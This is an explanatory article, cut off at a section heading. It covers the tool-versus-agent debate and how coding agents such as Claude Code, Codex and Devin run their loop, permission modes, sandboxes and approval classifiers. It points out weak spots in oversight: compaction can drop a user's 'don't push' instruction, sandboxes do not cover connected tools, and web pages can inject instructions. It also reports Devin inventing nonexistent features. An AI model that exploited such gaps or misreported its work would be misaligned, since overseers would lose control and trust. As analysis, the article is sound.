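# Autonomous coding agents as the first commercially successful general AI agents

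## What did the argument that tools become agents predict?

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them, run commands and react to the results until it has finished a programming task. Well-known examples are Devin (from Cognition), Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and the agent mode of the code editor Cursor. Between 2024 and 2026, programming software moved from suggesting lines of code to carrying out whole tasks. Over the same period, coding agents grew into a large business while most other AI agents were still small.

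People who worried about advanced AI had argued since 2011 over whether such a shift would come. Some expected AI to stay an adviser, with a human taking every action. Others expected competition and better performance to lead people to replace the adviser with a system that acts. This tool-to-agent prediction predates all of the products above, so their record is a useful test of it.

### Programming terms

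A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. A token is the unit of text that such a model processes and produces, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A codebase is all the files that make up a piece of software. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and checks whether the result matches what the programmer expected. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which other people can review before they merge (accept) it.

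Programmers use language models in three ways. Suppose an online shop rounds some prices wrongly. With completion, a programmer finds the faulty file and starts typing a correction; the model proposes the next few lines, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. With chat, the programmer describes the fault, reads the model's explanation, copies the suggested fix into the file and runs the tests. With an agent, the programmer describes the fault, and the model searches the codebase, edits the file and runs the tests. If a test fails, the model reads the error message and tries again. Once the tests pass, it opens a pull request.

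Completion and chat use tool AI, which gives information or suggestions and leaves every action to a human. A coding agent is an agent AI, which chooses and carries out actions itself to complete a task. It needs no goals of its own, since the programmer supplies the task, but it needs some ability to cope with surprises. *45 Thoughts About Agents* gives the example of a bot that books flights by following a fixed script. The bot gets stuck when the airline changes its booking procedure, so it is not an agent, though people often call it one.

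### Karnofsky's case for tools

The distinction became widely known through Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and people kept asking it about the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The institute expected an AGI to pursue some built-in goal too powerfully for anyone to stop it, and therefore thought everything depended on choosing the goal well. Karnofsky objected that an AGI need not pursue a goal at all.

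His example was Google Maps. It considers many possible routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings, pick another or ignore the advice. The software is much better than the driver at planning routes, and yet it does nothing in the world except display its answer. Karnofsky generalised this into two steps:

1. Calculate which action A would score highest on some measure P, given the available data D.
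2. Either display A to the user, with its likely consequences and the alternatives (a tool), or execute A (an agent).

A tool and an agent do the same calculation. In the shop example, A is an edit to the pricing file and P is whether the prices come out right; a chat model displays the edit, while a coding agent applies it. If programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can build a system that only calculates. Karnofsky argued that practically all existing software allowed this separation, so a tool ought to be the "default picture" of how AGI would work. He also thought such a tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

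Because the steps are easy to separate, they are also easy to join, and Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already argued over this by email. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a supporter of the institute, suggested that it would be "rather trivial" to add a main loop, a few lines of code that keep asking the tool for the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky granted that this was probably so. Tallinn added that rival groups would be under pressure to cut the time their system spent waiting for human input. Karnofsky agreed but did not find the pressure very relevant, because he thought that whoever switched on such a system first, even by a day, would probably win before any rivalry could develop. In a later email he argued that, with software in general, people do not connect it to something that acts until they are very confident that doing so is safe. He had written earlier that Google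 Maps does not drive the car unless someone hooks the car up to it, and that no reasonable person would be tempted to do so.

Programming came up as well. Tallinn pointed out that software teams are always looking for programming talent, and found it plausible that a team with a capable AI would put it to work as a programmer. Karnofsky expected them to do so in the manner of Google Maps: they would ask the AI for improvements and then consider its suggestions. (Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, took part in the phone call that started the exchange.)

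By the end, Karnofsky thought the disagreement was less about computer science than about philosophy and guesses about how people would use such an AI. He and Tallinn largely agreed on the technical point. They disagreed about whether users and developers would choose to leave out the execution step, and a market can provide better evidence on that than a thought experiment.

Karnofsky also left some room for autonomy. In the 2012 post, he allowed that an AI that collects data might skip particular steps of human review after experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. He regarded people who might rush to build agents in a race for power as reckless, and thought the remedy was security measures to stop them.

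### The economic part of Gwern's reply

Gwern Branwen gave the fullest answer in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure he describes acts on the people who build, buy and use AI. He makes one argument about economics and another about intelligence, and either could be right without the other.

The economic part of the argument starts from the premise that users want results. Drivers use directions to reach a destination, and investors use stock advice to make a profit. A tool supplies only the directions or the advice and leaves the rest of the work to the customer. On this view, Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a satisfactory product, is a stopgap until cars drive themselves.

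Gwern then turns to speed. When one step of a process gets faster, the steps that have not changed take up a growing share of the total time, and the human is usually one of those steps. The rule behind this is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. If a step takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

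In a hypothetical ten-hour job, a programmer spends three hours writing code, two hours reviewing it and five hours on everything else, such as finding out what the customer needs. If an AI makes writing the code ten times faster (p = 0.3, s = 10), that part takes 18 minutes, but the whole job still takes 7.3 hours, a speedup of only 1.37. If the team also skips the review, the job takes 5.3 hours, a speedup of 1.89.

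| Writing code | Review | Total time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 1.00 |
| 10 times faster | 2 hours | 7.3 hours | 1.37 |
| instant | 2 hours | 7 hours | 1.43 |
| 10 times faster | none | 5.3 hours | 1.89 |
| instant | none | 5 hours | 2.00 |

Once writing is ten times faster, a better model can barely speed up the job by improving that step further. Even instant code raises the overall speedup only from 1.37 to 1.43. Dropping the review helps far more, and its benefit has grown. It would have made the original job 1.25 times faster, and it now makes the remaining job 1.38 times faster. The effect is much stronger where approval is the only human step. If a machine and a human approver each account for half the time, removing the approver doubles the speed. After the machine becomes ten times faster, removing the approver makes the process eleven times faster.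 This is the mechanism behind Gwern's claim that the gain from replacing the human rises as the AI improves, to the point where it may be worth using an AI that is worse than the human in many other respects.

This calculation assumes that review takes no longer than before, which may not hold. If the AI's code is harder to check and review doubles to four hours, the ten-hour job takes 9.3 hours and the speedup falls to 1.08. Developers would then be more tempted to skip the review, and skipping it would be more dangerous. Amdahl's law covers only time, so it leaves out the harm from mistakes that a reviewer would have caught.

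Gwern's examples come mostly from outside programming. In high-frequency trading, if a human accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double the firm's speed, so no profitable firm can keep many humans in the loop. In "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and the human role shrank to preparing openings. The chess case shows how a human contribution can shrink to almost nothing, but not how often that happens, because chess has exact rules and its programs were exceptionally strong.

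Human approval can also become a formality. The more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, and the less practice they get in checking. Gwern compares them to drivers who follow their GPS without thinking, and cites signs that work pressure was leading the human overseers of American military drones to approve decisions without scrutiny. Counting how often a human clicks "approve" would not reveal this change.

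Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare but very bad outcomes, fear of failures that hit many systems at once, and particular circumstances may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". He also expects buyers to stay with tools where agents are considerably worse. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the prediction hard to refute. He set no date, and a defender can explain any industry without agents by saying that something is holding the pressure back. The prediction is easiest to test where the restraints are weak and agents are about as good as the tools they would replace.

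### The intelligence part

Gwern put more weight on a second argument, that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more convenient. The simplest proof is that an agent can always choose only to report its answer, as a tool does, so it does at least as well as a tool, and better where acting helps. Gwern notes that this requires the agent to have enough experience to learn when acting is useless, and enough time left for the gains from trying things out to outweigh the losses.

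The more informative version of the argument is that a system that can choose what to look at next learns faster than one that takes whatever examples it happens to get. Imagine a scale from 0 to 1 with a hidden point at which the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". A learner that receives the answers at random places needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the point to within 0.001. A learner that can pick the places needs only ten, because it can ask about the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the point, and repeat. For an error of ε, the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Gwern cites this result for a toy problem, and real gains are usually much smaller.

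A learner that chooses its own actions also encounters situations that are missing from other people's data. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model that only imitates experts never sees those mistakes or how to recover from them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman after it played against itself and explored positions that no human game contained. Similarly, a model that has read a great deal of finished code has seen few of the failed attempts that came before it. It encounters its own errors if it writes code, runs it and gets a signal about whether it worked.

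However, Gwern weakens his argument by using "action" very broadly. He includes choosing which part of its input a neural network concentrates on (a mechanism called attention), which examples it trains on, and even how it is designed. A model can have all of these and still only display an answer, which makes it a tool in Karnofsky's sense. These examples support the view that flexible computation is useful, but only the cases in which a system acts on something outside itself and learns from the result, as AlphaGo did with its games, are evidence about whether agents will outperform tools. Gwern also concedes that training by trial and error is harder to set up, can need far more computing power, and is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

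*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. When someone asks a tool AI for the best plan given the available resources, one of those resources is the AI itself. It may be better than anything else at carrying out parts of the plan, so the best plan is likely to use it. For example, when a programmer asks a chat model how to fix twenty files, the most efficient answer is often to let the model fix them.

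### Objections

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak questioned the link between intelligence and agency. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, but the strength belongs to the person and the forklift together. Barak saw GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, in the same way. Developers spend the vast majority of the computing power on teaching the model to continue text, which produces a general problem-solver with no aims. A human can use it, and so can an AI agent, which developers may build from the same model with comparatively little further training or even with a suitable prompt.

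In discussion with readers, Barak accepted that people would build agents, that agents would be useful, and that humans need not always stay in the loop, so he was not defending the position Gwern attacks. He argued that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. In his view, the predictor supplies nearly all the intelligence (he put its share of the computing power at 99.9% for a model like GPT-3.5), and a thin layer on top turns it into an assistant or an agent. Barak therefore disputes the part of Gwern's argument about intelligence but not the economic part. His objection also depends on how developers divide computing power, which they can change. If they used much more of it to train models through action, and the models improved as a result, the forklift analogy would no longer fit them well.

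A simpler objection is that much successful software has never become agentic. Spreadsheets and word processors do nothing until somebody types, and no autonomous rival has replaced them. Defenders of the prediction can answer that until recently nobody could build an agent good enough to compete. But capable agents may still not replace them, because people often use a spreadsheet or a blank document to work out what they think, and they cannot hand over a task they have not yet defined. Gwern himself lists Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win out economically despite the advantages of agency.

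Defining "agent" too broadly would also make the prediction trivially true. In a footnote, Gwern suggests that Google Maps is a "secret agent" because Google constantly experiments on its users to increase traffic and revenue, and the routes it displays change where people drive. By that definition, almost every online service is an agent. A fair test needs the narrower meaning, in which the AI itself carries out the steps of a task.

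*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion held eleven years after Karnofsky's post, was an early attempt to judge the prediction. One participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, whose first products did behave like tools, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because developers were turning those models into agents as fast as they could. More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, stated flatly that laboratories make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Both sources describe what developers were trying to do, not whether customers would pay for the result or how much control they would give up.

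### Three testable claims

Applied to programming, the prediction comes down to three claims that evidence could support or undermine.

The first prediction is that buyers will prefer agents. When completion, chat and agents are all available and the agents are not considerably worse, spending and use should shift towards agents. Programmers trying agents and then going back to suggestions would count against this, as would agents selling only while their makers charged less than they cost to run.

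The second prediction is that as models improve, people will let them take more actions without asking and will look less closely at the actions they still approve. Karnofsky also expected people to drop review steps that had proved unnecessary, so a decline in approval would not by itself settle the dispute. The two views differ on whether people establish that a step is safe to skip before they skip it. Karnofsky expected that they would, while Gwern expected them to skip it because waiting slows them down too much, whether or not anyone had established that it was safe.

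The third prediction is that training on action makes models better, so models that have learned by writing code, running it and seeing the outcome should outperform models that have only learned to continue text. Gwern claims that this training should improve a model even at work that a tool could do, such as explaining a fault or judging whether someone else's code is correct. An improvement at operating a computer would be only weak evidence for this, because practice at a task usually helps with that task.

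## How does a coding agent carry out a task?

Coding agents work much like the main loop that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. A language model can only produce text, but some of that text can be a request, in a fixed format, to open a file or run a command. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, reads the request, carries it out and sends back the result. The model does what Karnofsky called calculating, and the harness does the executing. Claude Code is a harness that calls Anthropic's Claude models, and Codex is one that calls OpenAI's GPT models.

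A harness can be very short. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, a command line. Its reported score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, is in the same range as those of harnesses about a thousand times larger, although developers reported these scores themselves, using different models at different dates. Most of the extra code in the larger products handles safety, error recovery, cost and add-ons. Tallinn was therefore roughly right about the size of the loop, but the loop works only with a capable model. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now train models specifically to use tools.

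### The loop

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) sets out the loop that Codex, Claude Code and several other agents share. The version below adds a permission check and a limit on the number of turns to it.

```
history = general instructions + tool descriptions
          + project instructions + the task
turns = 0

repeat:
    if history is nearly too long for the model:
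        replace older messages with a summary
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply requests no action:
        show reply to the user and stop
    if turns = limit:
        stop and report that the limit was reached
    for each requested action:
        if the rules, or the user, permit it:
            result = run(action)
        else:
            result = "permission denied"
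        add result to history
    turns = turns + 1
```

The model chooses each action after receiving the result of the last one, rather than following an order of steps written into the program. The same loop can therefore fix a bug, write a new feature or answer a question about the code. If an action is refused, the model receives the refusal as a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

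The model has no memory between calls, so the harness sends the whole history each time. If each of 20 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the final history holds 40,000 tokens, but the model has received 420,000 in total. In general, the total for n turns of k tokens each is kn(n + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI avoids most of the repeated processing. Its servers save the results of processing the unchanged beginning of the history and process only the new part. This works only if the beginning matches exactly, so when a user changes a setting partway through, Codex usually adds a message at the end instead of editing earlier ones.

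The loop normally ends when the model replies without requesting an action. The loop does not check whether the bug is fixed. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers building on Claude Code's loop, the end state "success" means only that the model finished without an error and without reaching a limit. Developers can add their own check at that point and can cap the number of turns or the money spent. Anthropic sets neither cap by default.

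### One bug from report to pull request

Take the online shop that rounds some prices wrongly. A customer reports that an item priced at 5.35 cost 2.67 in a half-price sale, although the shop rounds half a cent up and should have charged 2.68. The shop's code is in Python, a common programming language. A programmer starts Claude Code in a terminal, pastes in the report and asks for a fix and a pull request. She has chosen Manual mode, in which the harness lets the model read files freely but asks her before most edits and commands. The session might go like this:

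1. The model requests a search for the word "discount". The harness returns the names of a pricing file and a file of twelve tests. The programmer sees the search on her screen and has nothing to decide.
2. The model requests both files. The pricing code multiplies the price by the discount and rounds the result to two decimal places. One of the tests expects half of 5.33 to come out as 2.67.
3. The model proposes a thirteenth test, which expects 2.68 for half of 5.35. The programmer reads the new lines and approves them, then approves a run of the tests. The new test fails with 2.67, so the agent has reproduced the fault.
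4. The model explains that Python stores 5.35 as a binary number very slightly below 5.35. Half of it is just under 2.675 and rounds down. The model proposes exact decimal arithmetic instead, and the programmer approves the edit and another run.
5. The new test passes, but the old test for 5.33 now fails with 2.66. Python's decimal arithmetic rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit unless the code specifies otherwise, so 2.675 becomes 2.68 but 2.665 becomes 2.66.
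6. With this error message in its history, the model proposes an explicit instruction to round halves up. The programmer approves the edit and a third run, and all thirteen tests pass.
7. The model requests a command that saves the change on a separate branch, uploads it and opens a pull request. The programmer approves. The model then replies with a short summary and no further request, and the loop ends.
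8. A colleague reads the pull request, decides that the change is right and merges it.

The search in the first step is ordinary text matching. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of their eleven harnesses searched code using embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that many AI search products use. In the fifth step, a programmer using a chat model would have had to find out herself that decimal arithmetic broke something else.

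She gave seven approvals: three for edits, three for test runs and one for the pull request. Under the two products' current rules, the same session would need fewer approvals in other settings.

| Setting | Approvals before the pull request opens |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | 7 |
| Claude Code, Manual, with the test command approved in advance | 4 |
| Claude Code, Accept edits, with the test command approved in advance | 1 |
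| Codex, default preset | 1 |
| Claude Code, Auto, if its checker blocks nothing | 0 |

The colleague's decision in the eighth step is separate from all of these. Approving every command doesn't stop a programmer from merging a bad change, and a programmer can review the finished change carefully without having approved any commands.

### Permission modes and sandboxes

A permission mode determines which actions an agent may take without asking, and a sandbox limits what a command can reach once it is running. Approval alone is not enough, because a programmer who approves the test command also approves whatever the test files do, and a faulty or malicious one could delete her documents or upload her passwords. A sandbox removes much of this risk because programs that a command starts inherit its limits, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains.

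Codex has separate settings for its sandbox and its approval policy. The sandbox can allow only reading, allow edits and routine commands inside the project folder, or impose no restrictions. The approval policy can make the agent ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only before going beyond the sandbox, or never ask. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default for a project under version control lets the agent work inside the project folder without network access and makes it ask before doing anything more. The upload in the shop example needs the network, so one approval remains. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, so they hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

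Bolin notes, however, that the sandbox applies to Codex's own command-line tool and not to tools that users connect from elsewhere, which need their own safeguards. If a user turns on network access, the model may also follow instructions contained in a web page. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company limits this risk in its own use by letting Codex reach expected sites, blocking certain others, and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

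Claude Code's modes differ mainly in who approves the agent's actions. Manual mode leaves most decisions to the user. Accept edits mode allows file changes inside the project folder without asking. Plan mode lets the model investigate and propose a plan, but normally blocks edits until the user approves it. In Auto mode, a second model, the classifier, makes most of the approval decisions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the harness first applies the user's own rules, then allows most reading and most edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the requested actions. When Claude Code itself sends the request, it leaves out the contents of files and web pages so that hostile text in them cannot directly influence the decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total,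 the harness goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, where nobody can be asked, the agent carries on without the blocked action.

By default, the classifier also stops the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. But Anthropic warns that Auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and the classifier can misjudge risk. Two other modes never ask the user for approval. One refuses everything the user has not allowed in advance, and the other skips nearly all checks. Anthropic recommends the second only for isolated environments.

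Codex also has an automatic reviewer, but it examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox, and everything inside it runs without review. Claude Code's classifier examines most commands wherever they run, and users can combine it with a sandbox. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared five harnesses and found more variation in this security layer than in any other component. Approval counts are therefore hard to compare across products.

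### How long tasks stay manageable

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call. The agent's history of file contents, test output and failed attempts takes up space in it. Answers tend to get worse as this history grows, even before the window is full. Mini-SWE-Agent has no way to manage a growing history and crashes when it exceeds the window, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of thirteen agents.

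The usual remedy is compaction. When the history passes a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, typically a summary written by a model. The full record often remains on disk, but rereading it at every compaction would be expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing a history of 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore continue from the summary, and the next compaction summarises it along with whatever has happened since.

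To test how much information compaction can lose, Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses, and a control experiment showed that compaction caused the errors. A Bloom filter, a data structure built for this kind of question, did far better in the same space. Ordinary programming is much less demanding than this test, because few tasks depend on remembering thousands of arbitrary items, and an agent can reopen a file if the summary omits a detail. But if the summary omits a remark the user made an hour ago, the agent cannot recover it, because the remark exists only in the conversation.

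For this reason developers put lasting rules in a project file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and the harness includes it with each request. The shop's file might contain the rounding rule and the command that runs the tests. Such files also give the model knowledge that the code does not contain. According to Robbes and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues observed 19 developers using Cursor and found that missing project knowledge was the main barrier to success and that supplying it helped.

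Skills are instructions for a particular kind of job, such as preparing a release. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model receives only a short description of each skill at the start, and the harness saves space by loading the full text only when the model uses that skill. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined support a common format for skills. Eight support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside services. With MCP, the agent in the shop example could fetch the customer's complaint directly from the support system.

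A subagent is a second run of the loop with its own history. The main agent gives it a part of the task, such as finding every place where the shop calculates a price. The subagent may read fifty files, but only its final report enters the main agent's history. Like compaction, this saves space but loses any detail the report leaves out. Harnesses can also restrict what a subagent may do. The harness described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses a planning subagent that can read files but not change them.

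### Agents on the user's machine, in the cloud and in parallel

An agent in a terminal or editor works on the user's own files. As Anthropic explains, it can run any command the user could run, subject to the permission settings. The user can watch it work and type a correction at any point, which the model receives before its next step. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but these copies cannot be used to undo a change to a remote database or a live website.

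A cloud agent works on a copy of the project in an isolated environment, and it usually gives the user a pull request at the end instead of asking questions at each step. Codex's cloud version begins with a set-up phase, when the environment can use the network to install the software the project needs. Before the agent starts, OpenAI removes the passwords and keys used in set-up and, by default, cuts off internet access. This protects the credentials, but a test that needs one would fail. In Cursor's *Cloud Agents*, each agent has a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which it can build, use and test the software even while the user's computer is offline. The user can also take control of the machine's desktop and then hand it back.

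When a cloud agent edits a disposable copy without asking for approval, it has not yet affected the shop, and a human can still reject the whole result. This is closer to Karnofsky's picture, in which people drop a check once they have good reason to think that is safe, than running a local agent with all its checks switched off. Internet access or live passwords in the cloud environment would weaken the comparison.

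Users can also run several agents at once, each on its own task. On one machine, they can give each agent a separate working copy of the project. In the cloud, each agent has its own environment. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and academic collaborators, found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. In the summary of their talk *Giving coding agents their own computers* (Anthropic, 2026), two Cursor engineers argue that agents on a user's machine compete for its resources, which limits them to one or two tasks at a time. The engineers were presenting Cursor's cloud product, but the limit is plausible for large projects.

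Running agents on more machines still requires coordination. If one agent corrects the rounding while another rewrites the discount rules, each change may pass its own tests but fail when combined with the other. Somebody also has to review three pull requests in the time that one used to take, so review becomes a larger share of the job, as Amdahl's law predicts. Agents can do some of the coordinating themselves, but Anthropic still calls its feature for this, agent teams, experimental and leaves it off by default.

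### Where the loop breaks

Suppose the shop's accountants had always wanted exact halves rounded to the nearest even digit, and the old test for 5.33 merely recorded what the old code did. The agent's first fix would then have been right, and its second, made to satisfy the old test, would be wrong. All thirteen tests would still pass, and rerunning them could not reveal the misread requirement because the old test contains the same misreading. A plan is a better place to catch the misreading than a single command, and users seem to treat plans that way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Splitting up the work may also help. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, developers who handed over a whole task succeeded less often than those who divided it into parts, although with 19 participants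 the difference may partly reflect who chose to divide the work. Auto mode makes misreadings harder to catch because it encourages the model to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

If the programmer writes "don't push until I've looked", Auto mode's classifier treats this as a reason to block an upload. But the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that compaction may remove it. A written rule that forbids the command stays in force even then.

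In the worked example, the first fix failed and the second succeeded. A weaker model might have alternated between two fixes, each correcting one item's price and breaking the other's. The basic loop does not measure progress, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that without explicit controls the loop can repeat indefinitely and run up costs. Each failed attempt also lengthens the history and brings the next compaction closer. A limit on turns or spending stops the waste but may leave the code half changed. Users often step in before then. SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions that Johnston and colleagues cite, contains many user corrections.

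Tests can also pass while the fault remains. Suppose the shop's invoices use their own copy of the rounding code, which no test covers. The agent corrects the pricing file, all thirteen tests pass, the model generates a message that the bug is fixed, and the harness records a success. The colleague who reviews the pull request sees a sensible change with a new test and merges it, but the customer's next invoice still shows 2.67.

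## How did coding products move from suggesting code to taking on tasks?

In 2022, no product on sale could have taken the shop's rounding bug from complaint to pull request. GitHub Copilot, which the code-hosting service GitHub released to the public that June, could only complete code, usually the next few lines and sometimes a whole function. Copilot gained 400,000 subscribers in its first month, according to Contrary Research, a site run by an investment firm. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, let programmers get help through chat, but they still had to apply each fix themselves.

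In March 2024, Devin offered to take over programming tasks almost completely, but models could rarely complete such tasks on their own. The agents that programmers adopted over the next year kept users much more involved in the work, and their makers let users hand over larger tasks as the models improved.

| Date | Product | What a user could hand over | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | GitHub Copilot | Nothing beyond the next few lines | Editor |
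| March 2024 | Devin (early access) | A whole task | Cognition's cloud |
| November 2024 | Agent modes in Cursor and Windsurf | A change across several files | Editor |
| February 2025 | Copilot agent mode (preview) | A change across several files | Editor |
| February 2025 | Claude Code (preview; general release in May) | A whole task, with approvals along the way | Terminal on the user's machine |
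| April 2025 | Codex command-line tool | A whole task, with approvals along the way | Terminal on the user's machine |
| May 2025 | Codex cloud agent | Several tasks at once | OpenAI's cloud |
| February 2026 | Codex desktop app | Several tasks, managed from one window | Mac, later also Windows |
| April to June 2026 | Devin for Terminal, Devin Desktop | Tasks shared between local and cloud agents | User's machine and cloud |
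| July 2026 | Codex in the ChatGPT app | Coding tasks, from an app people already used for chat | ChatGPT app |
| November 2026 | Grok Build (formerly Cursor) | The same tasks as Cursor, in an interface designed for agents | Desktop app |

### Devin's launch

The start-up Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024 in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024). A user described a task, and Devin worked on it in its own sandbox with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. In one of Wu's examples, Devin fixed a bug in how sympy, a Python library for algebra, calculates logarithms. It set up the project, reproduced the bug, wrote a fix and tested it. The agent in the rounding example followed much the same sequence, but the programmer approved its steps. Most people could not yet try Devin on their own code because Cognition admitted users from a waiting list.

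Cognition supported its claims with a score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source projects. An agent resolves a problem if its code change passes a set of tests. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) contrasts SWE-bench with HumanEval, an earlier benchmark that covered only standalone functions. Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of the benchmark. The best previous result was 1.96%, or 4.80% for models that were told which files to edit.

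This was a sevenfold improvement, but Devin still resolved only about one problem in seven. The benchmark's tests identify the successful attempts automatically, whereas a customer who handed over seven bugs would have had to work out for herself which fix was right.

### Answer.AI's trial

Answer.AI, a company that regularly experiments with programming tools, spent a month giving Devin real work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reported 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results from 20 tasks. The first two tasks were successes. Devin copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention. It also built a program for checking the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn, following instructions that Whitaker sent from his phone. The third success was a set of research notes. The code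 in them was not fully correct, but the user only wanted a general idea of how to build something.

Devin did worst on existing software, where professional programmers spend much of their time. Nine of the 20 tasks involved reviewing or changing existing code, and of those, seven failed and two were inconclusive. One team member asked Devin for a feature that compares what a user types with values in a database. He spent several hours on Devin's attempts, gave up, and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes. On another task, Devin worked for more than a day on a set-up that the hosting service does not support, and made up features that the service did not have. The team also could not predict which tasks would succeed.

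The 90-minute feature shows how delegation can cost more time than it saves. Suppose a programmer needs T minutes to do a task herself, and d minutes to describe it to an agent and check the result. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, she spends s minutes trying to rescue the attempt and then does the task herself. On average, delegation saves time if

d + (1 − p)(s + T) < T, that is, if p > (d + s) / (T + s)

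If T = 90 and d = 15 (a guess), the agent needs to succeed only 17% of the time when she abandons every failed attempt immediately (s = 0), but 72% of the time when she spends three hours on each failure. Devin succeeded 3 times in 20, or 15%, which is below even the lower figure.

The test covered only twenty tasks at one company, and the testers judged the results themselves. Three of the five tasks that changed existing projects also ran into trouble with nbdev, a notebook-based development tool that many programmers never use. But Husain did not have the same difficulty with the company's internal tools in Cursor, where a programmer can correct the model after each small step. A Stanford researcher who had also tried Devin wrote in *Hands-on Experience with Devin* that the report "immediately resonated". In its own later review, Cognition (2025) rated Devin's execution as junior-level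 and recommended it for tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours.

The Answer.AI team decided to stay with products in which the developer leads. This fits Gwern's prediction, since he expected buyers to keep using tools wherever agents were considerably worse.

### Agents in the editor and the terminal

Cursor started in 2023 as an editor designed around AI suggestions and added an agent in November 2024. That same month, a competitor, Codeium, released Windsurf, an editor with its own agent, and GitHub previewed agent mode for Copilot in February 2025. With these products, a programmer could ask for a change that affected several files and see the edits appear in her editor. If the agent misunderstood her, she could stop it after a minute instead of discovering the mistake hours later.

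Claude Code began as an experiment by one engineer. Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in 2024, after nearly seven years at Meta, and spent his first weeks trying out what Claude could do, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, which relays a CNN report. A few months later he made a tool that let the model operate a computer directly. He tested it with a question unrelated to software development, asking what music he was listening to. To his surprise, Claude wrote a program to find out and gave him the answer, although he had not explained how.

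Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025, together with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and opened the tool to the general public in May. Claude Code ran in a terminal, a window for typed commands, on the programmer's computer. Programmers could hand it a whole task, as they could with Devin, but it worked on their own copy of the project, with their software already installed, and asked for permission before most actions. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new language models on his blog, wrote in *2025: The year in LLMs* (2025) that this "quiet release" was the most impactful event of the year.

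Johnston and colleagues describe the first release of OpenAI's Codex, in April 2025, as also available only from the command line and limited in scope. (OpenAI had used the name before, for the 2021 model behind the first version of Copilot.) In May, OpenAI added a cloud agent that let a user hand over several tasks at once and receive a proposed change for each. This was the same kind of delegation Devin had offered when it launched fourteen months earlier.

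### Why use jumped around the turn of 2025 to 2026

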